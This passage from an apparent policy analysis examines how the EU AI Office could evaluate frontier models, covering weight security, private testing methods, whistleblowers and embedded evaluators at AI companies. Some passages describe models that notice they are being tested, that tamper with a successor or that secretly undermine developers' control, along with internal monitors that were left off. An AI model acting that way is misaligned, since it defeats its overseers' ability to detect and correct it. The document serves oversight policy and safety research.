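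Each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. For example, suppose each place that stores the weights has a 2% chance of a successful theft in a year, independently of the others. Giving one copy to a regulator raises the risk of at least one theft from 2% to about 4%. If ten other governments demanded copies as well, it would reach about 21%. This is why BSA's warning about setting a precedent matters. The association also cites a 2024 RAND study that catalogued 38 ways of attacking model weights.

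In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, the EU's medicines regulator, disclosed a cyberattack in which hackers accessed confidential documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online weeks later. An EU body that held the weights of a leading AI model would be at least as attractive a target.

The Commission can demand "access to model weights", which does not necessarily mean taking a copy, but the 2026 regulation does not rule that out. The regulation requires companies to send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which proves who sent a file but does not hide its contents. This is adequate for a letter but far from adequate for model weights. The Commission may specify other technical requirements for transmission, but it does not have to.

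### Testing a model without handing it over

The Commission can avoid holding the weights by testing the model where it is hosted, but this may expose the tests to the company. Bucknall and colleagues call this a "mutual privacy problem". A privacy problem arises when the evaluator requires information that the model owner wants to keep private. It becomes mutual when the owner also requires information that the evaluator wants to keep private.

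The evaluator's most important secret is usually the test, because a company that has seen the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test, used only a "semi-private" set of puzzles to test OpenAI's o3 model because it ran on an interface that OpenAI controlled. Tests about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain dangerous information, so a company that receives the Commission's questions needs to protect them too.

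A company has reason to monitor evaluators to make sure they are testing its model and not extracting it. Evaluators need to know which version of the model they have, because the company could give them a cautious version and sell a more helpful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version a unique but meaningless identifier, which would let evaluators check which version they have without learning how the versions differ.

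BSA believes that the AI Office can do its work with controlled interfaces, joint testing or secure computing environments, all of which leave the weights in the developer's custody. Each arrangement has a cost:

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Interface run by the company | The weights | The company can read the tests, and evaluators may not see the model's internals |
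| Tests on the company's premises | The weights, while allowing nearly any test | The company controls the machines, so evaluators cannot be sure that nobody is watching |
| Secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip | The weights from the evaluators, and the tests from the company | Both sides must approve the software in advance and trust the chip |
| Computing on encrypted data | Both, with less need to trust the chip | Speed, often by a factor of thousands |
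| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, while proving which model gave an answer | Speed, and the company can still read the tests |

In an enclave, the company loads its encrypted weights and the Commission its encrypted questions, and only the agreed results come out. This works well for a fixed set of questions, but much less well for an investigation in which evaluators see something odd and want to change the experiment, because each change needs new approval. The hardware also has security weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. It required physical access to the server, which a company has in its own data centre.

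Cryptographic methods rely more on mathematics than on hardware, but they are still too slow for most evaluations. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a single input correctly. An agent attacking a simulated network may need to process thousands of inputs, and leading models are far larger.

For now, the best choice for a serious investigation is probably an isolated cluster on the company's premises. Evaluators could explore the model freely there and save their most sensitive questions for an enclave. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging, which would help hide the tests, but it would have to trust the company to comply. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that existing methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly, so the Commission has good reason to invest in better ones before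 it needs them.

### American security concerns and the Commission's reply

BSA, a software trade group, objects to sharing model weights, and it speaks partly for OpenAI and Microsoft, which are both members. Anthropic agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use its Mythos model, but reportedly only once the EU had set up a secure way to do so.

The US government does not appear to have taken a public position on the AI Office's right to inspect American models, but its treatment of allies gives some indication of the position it might take. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. In September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). If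 it made the same demand about AI Office inspections, a company might miss the Commission's deadline while waiting for the US review. British testing is voluntary and can be delayed, but the Commission can fine a provider that fails to give access on time.

Testing on the company's premises would not necessarily solve this problem. The June order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, so it would also have stopped a European official from using the models in San Francisco.

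Within days of that order, the Commission said that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said it would remain a trusted partner. Virkkunen also called for cooperation on powerful models and less dependence on foreign technology. In October, Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, described the shut-off as brief but thought it had increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty.

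Virkkunen was talking about European customers, and being a trusted trading partner does not show that the Commission can keep a model safe. The Commission could make a better case by publishing the security standards it would apply to an evaluation. Article 78 also allows a confidentiality agreement with American regulators, which might persuade Washington that only a small group of officials would see test results.

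### Employees who report from inside

Employees can tell the Commission things it would not know to ask for. According to the European Commission, anyone who works with a provider of AI models or systems can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report possible violations securely. Companies that build on another company's model have a separate channel for complaints about the model's provider. The Office promises to treat both kinds of report confidentially.

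The law also protects people who use the tool. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive forbids employers to retaliate against employees, contractors, former staff or job applicants who report breaches. If a whistleblower suffers harm after reporting, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. Whistleblowers need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. This matters for unreleased models, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them and an engineer can hardly be expected to know.

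A confidentiality clause in an employment contract does not remove a whistleblower's legal protection. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, disclosing a trade secret is lawful if the whistleblower reasonably believes that this is necessary to reveal a breach. An engineer could therefore send the AI Office a memo about skipped safety tests. Sending the model's weights would be very hard to justify, because a description of the problem would be enough.

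The protection is weakest in the United States, where most of the leading developers' staff work. The directive operates through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in Dublin can rely on it, but one employed by the American parent company in San Francisco probably cannot. US trade secrets law gives immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of law, but its wording does not cover disclosures to EU officials.

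The Office also has to be careful how it uses a tip. If it immediately demands a memo that only five people have seen, the company may work out who the source was. A broader request for all records of the tests in question would make the source harder to identify and still oblige the company to produce the memo.

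## Proposals to place independent evaluators inside AI companies

The European Commission uses the term "embedded evaluation" for arrangements in which qualified, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, to assess systemic risks. This would routinely give outsiders a view of the company similar to the one whistleblowers can give the Commission, which it gets only when something troubles them enough to report it. On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to submit proposals for an online workshop on the subject in January 2027.

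The idea of placing independent evaluators inside AI companies gained support quickly. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all called for it. So far, such placements depend on contracts that companies choose to sign, and the AI Act does not mention them.

### What a test of the finished model misses

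Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The testing organisation Apollo gives three reasons why this is not enough, in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026):

- Some of the worst problems may arise while the company is using a model internally. A model with the wrong goals might, for example, try to tamper with its successor.
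- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.
- Models can notice that somebody is testing them.

Evaluators inside the company who suspect that a model behaves well only in tests can read logs of the work it has done for employees. They can also check whether the monitors were running, read incident records and talk to the engineers who were on duty. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training too, by examining snapshots of the model from different stages, the behaviour that training rewarded and how the company handled warning signs.

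Apollo argues that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. This is certainly true of the internal model involved, which OpenAI never meant to release. An embedded evaluator could have noticed that the monitors were off. But OpenAI's own staff overlooked the early warning signs, so an outsider might have missed them too.

### Who would choose, pay and direct the evaluators

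In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, asks companies to bring in several evaluators with different expertise. More than 100 people have signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators may charge fees, but not fees that depend on what they find, and they need funding that will continue if their findings embarrass the company.

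Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers only the risk that models secretly work against their developers. In Apollo's design, the developer makes specific claims about safety, and the evaluators try to verify or refute them and report publicly. This gives evaluators a manageable task, but a company can avoid making any claim it expects to fail.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes decisions. The paper sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

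| Level | What the audit offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for advanced AI |
| 2 | A view of risks across the company, with more access and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Still fewer assumptions that the auditors have not checked | Not yet feasible |
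| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help the AI Office decide how much weight to give an outside report. If a level 1 audit found no problems, the company might still have withheld the worst evidence. The Office's call also cites a GovAI white paper on embedded assessments, and several GovAI researchers helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

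Hungary's government proposed going much further in an informal discussion paper published in October, and its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea again at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts would join companies' work during development and testing. The team would assess the risks and could slow or stop the development of a model it considered dangerous. Tanács argued that voluntary promises by companies are not enough.

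| | AI Evaluator Forum | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators | The company | The company, under standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor | Presumably the EU |
| Who pays | Open, as long as pay does not depend on the findings | Probably the company at first, though the authors want alternatives | Presumably the EU |
| Who directs the work | The evaluators | The auditors, within a standard process | The EU team |
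| What the public sees | Methods, findings and evidence, after a time-limited review for redactions | A summary or redacted report | Not settled |
| Can evaluators stop a model? | No | No | Yes |

Apollo acknowledges that its own approach, embedded evaluation, may achieve little if companies ignore the findings. Giving evaluators the power to stop a model would address this weakness, but engineers would have good reason to be guarded around people who could halt their project. They may tell more to a team that only reports, though this helps only if someone with authority reads the reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

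### The first assessments at OpenAI

The closest example to a completed embedded assessment took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had deep access for three weeks to test how the company monitors its internal AI agents. METR's October report disclosed that, when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have discovered this. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models, which shows that even a short visit can change a company's practices.

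OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilots differ considerably in subject and terms.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run.

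Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. From early December, its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many records of past training and OpenAI's written safety arguments. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for further access.

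Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal computations, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well be valuable, but a supervisor should not treat it as an independent assessment.

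In September, Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access. Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, so its pilot would not meet the AI Office's definition of embedded evaluation. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

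### What the AI Office wants to know

The European Commission groups its questions for the January workshop under qualifications, access and transparency. It will select participants based on their proposals and combine the submissions into a document for discussion. The workshop cannot impose duties, but the questions indicate what the Office might later expect from companies.

The Office starts from the qualification criteria it discussed in July for outside evaluators under the Code of Practice, and asks what else embedded evaluators would need. Their best work may be confidential, so an evaluator who spent four months inside a company may be unable to show anyone the results. The company could vouch for the evaluator, but then evaluators would rely on the people they had assessed to give them a reference. It would be better to let the Office read the earlier work in confidence.

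The Office also asks whether embedded evaluators should have public grades, and whether a regulator should award them. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The AI Office could do this job itself if it had enough experts to judge the evaluators' work.

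The Office lists internal-only models, training data, logs of internal use, monitoring systems and incident records as examples of what evaluators could access. It also mentions advance notice of new training methods, which would let evaluators prepare for changes that might, for instance, make a model's reasoning harder to read. Internal-only models are the most significant example because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. If a company voluntarily lets evaluators in, they can examine these models even while that dispute is unresolved.

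The Office leaves open whether evaluators should stay continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals. If the term is fixed, the company knows when the evaluators will leave and can postpone a sensitive experiment until then. Continuous presence avoids this but gives evaluators more time to become friends with the people they assess, which may be why the Office also raises the possibility of rotating them. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodically examining things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with an additional review after a major release or serious incident, and automatically monitoring systems that change quickly.

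Evaluators may also find that the problem lies outside the subject they agreed to examine. If Transluce needs records that OpenAI will not provide, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Publicity puts some pressure on the company, but only people at OpenAI or its foundation can overrule a refusal. In a European scheme, the AI Office could decide such disputes.

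The questions on transparency are about what evaluators may publish, on what grounds a company may remove or delay material, and how a report should mark the gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's terms for the pilots are looser in some respects:

- Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request the removal of any non-public information.
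- OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may publish what it learned in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

The last condition has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may misremember or speak carelessly. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had cut a test short, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

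Both evaluators can explain how redactions affect their conclusions, as the AI Office suggests among other solutions. A reader who learns that the missing pages describe a training method, and that the conclusions do not depend on them, has little reason to worry. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that finding would not help an attacker.

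Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal models, but the Commission might still be able to obtain them. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the complete, unredacted report. The Commission could request that report under Article 91 if it needed it to check OpenAI's compliance, though OpenAI might object that the pages on internal models fall outside the Act.

### Leaks, dependence and a shortage of experts

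Embedded evaluators increase the number of people who could leak a company's secrets, though having them work on its premises and equipment limits the risk. The company can also vet them, as OpenAI does, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of a team. Evaluators will still remember what they saw, and because few organisations do this work, the same people may move from one developer to its rival. Each company will want assurance that they will not share its training methods.

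A company that vets evaluators could use the security check to exclude a critic. Transluce's agreement limits the screening to security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but that helps only if someone can challenge a dubious rejection.

A more fundamental objection is that the evaluators are too close to the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members draw on the same philanthropic money and that people move between them and AI companies. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's detailed standard for independence, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because it cannot address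 an evaluator's fear of losing future access after a harsh report.

These ties do not show that any evaluation was biased, and METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring is evidence that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings and be invited back. Some of the gaps are also easy to close with conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include both, and Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors.

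The fear of losing access is much harder to remove while companies choose their own evaluators. The Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation, but a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the evaluator's contract and give another reason. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Those inspectors work for the nuclear regulator, so a plant's owner cannot replace them with friendlier ones. The AI Office could get much of the same benefit without hiring all the evaluators if it assigned them to companies and paid them from a fund that all providers contributed to.

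The shortage of people would remain. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months to examine one type of risk at one company. Placing six permanent evaluators at every provider that the strictest part of the Code was expected to cover would require between 30 and 90 people, and the AI Office's whole safety unit has just over 40 employees. The Office could start with the two or three developers whose models pose the greatest risks, and an accreditation programme might attract people from fields such as cybersecurity and auditing.

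Martino Lena argues that extra experts would still be grading companies by criteria the companies had set. Apollo's approach is open to this criticism, although its pilot includes some demanding claims, such as that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. One clear counterexample in the logs would refute that claim. Evaluators have nothing as definite to test when a company claims that a risk is "acceptable". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria.

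### Whether the present Act could require it

No provision of the AI Act expressly requires a company to admit embedded evaluators. Under current law, the Commission has three ways to come close to imposing such a requirement.

The European Commission could try to justify requiring embedded evaluators under Article 55 of the AI Act, which includes a duty to evaluate models by state-of-the-art methods. If most leading developers hosted evaluators, the Commission could argue that a company that refused was not using state-of-the-art methods. It hints at this argument in its call, where it asks for opinions on "state-of-the-art embedded evaluations". The argument is weak for now, because a few pilots at one company hardly establish a standard. It would also justify testing models more easily than interviewing staff, since the duty is to evaluate the model.

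The Code so far does not call for embedded evaluators. A new version could specify employee-like access for them, a minimum duration and limits on redaction, but companies would still be free not to sign it.

The second option is for independent experts to carry out an evaluation under Article 92. The rules set no time limit, so the experts could stay for some time if the evaluation required it. But they would not have access to staff, and the Commission would need a specific reason for the evaluation, so a permanent presence would be hard to justify.

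The most promising route is for a company to make a binding commitment under Article 93 to host evaluators. The company could agree to terms the Commission has no power to impose, such as staff interviews, access to internal models and evaluators chosen by the AI Office.

OpenAI and Anthropic might be willing to offer such a commitment. Both have publicly endorsed embedded evaluation, and both face possible proceedings over the 2026 incidents. The Commission should insist on better terms than those of OpenAI's pilots, above all that evaluators can report to the AI Office on internal-only models. Otherwise the company would be settling a case by promising what it already does. But a commitment would bind only the company that made it, so developers that made none could continue without evaluators.

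A duty for every provider and the Hungarian team's power to stop a model during development would both need new legislation. The Commission can restrict a model's sale but has no general power to halt its training. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has so far favoured cooperation. In September she spoke of supporting "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

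Legislation would also have to cover laboratories in the United States, where EU officials have no right of entry. Tanács wants the EU to seek an international agreement, which could solve this problem if the United States joined. Without one, the EU could require companies to host evaluators as a condition of selling advanced models in Europe. The law would then have to specify which models, offices and staff the evaluators could access. Otherwise, an American company could comply by giving them office space in Dublin while training its models in California.
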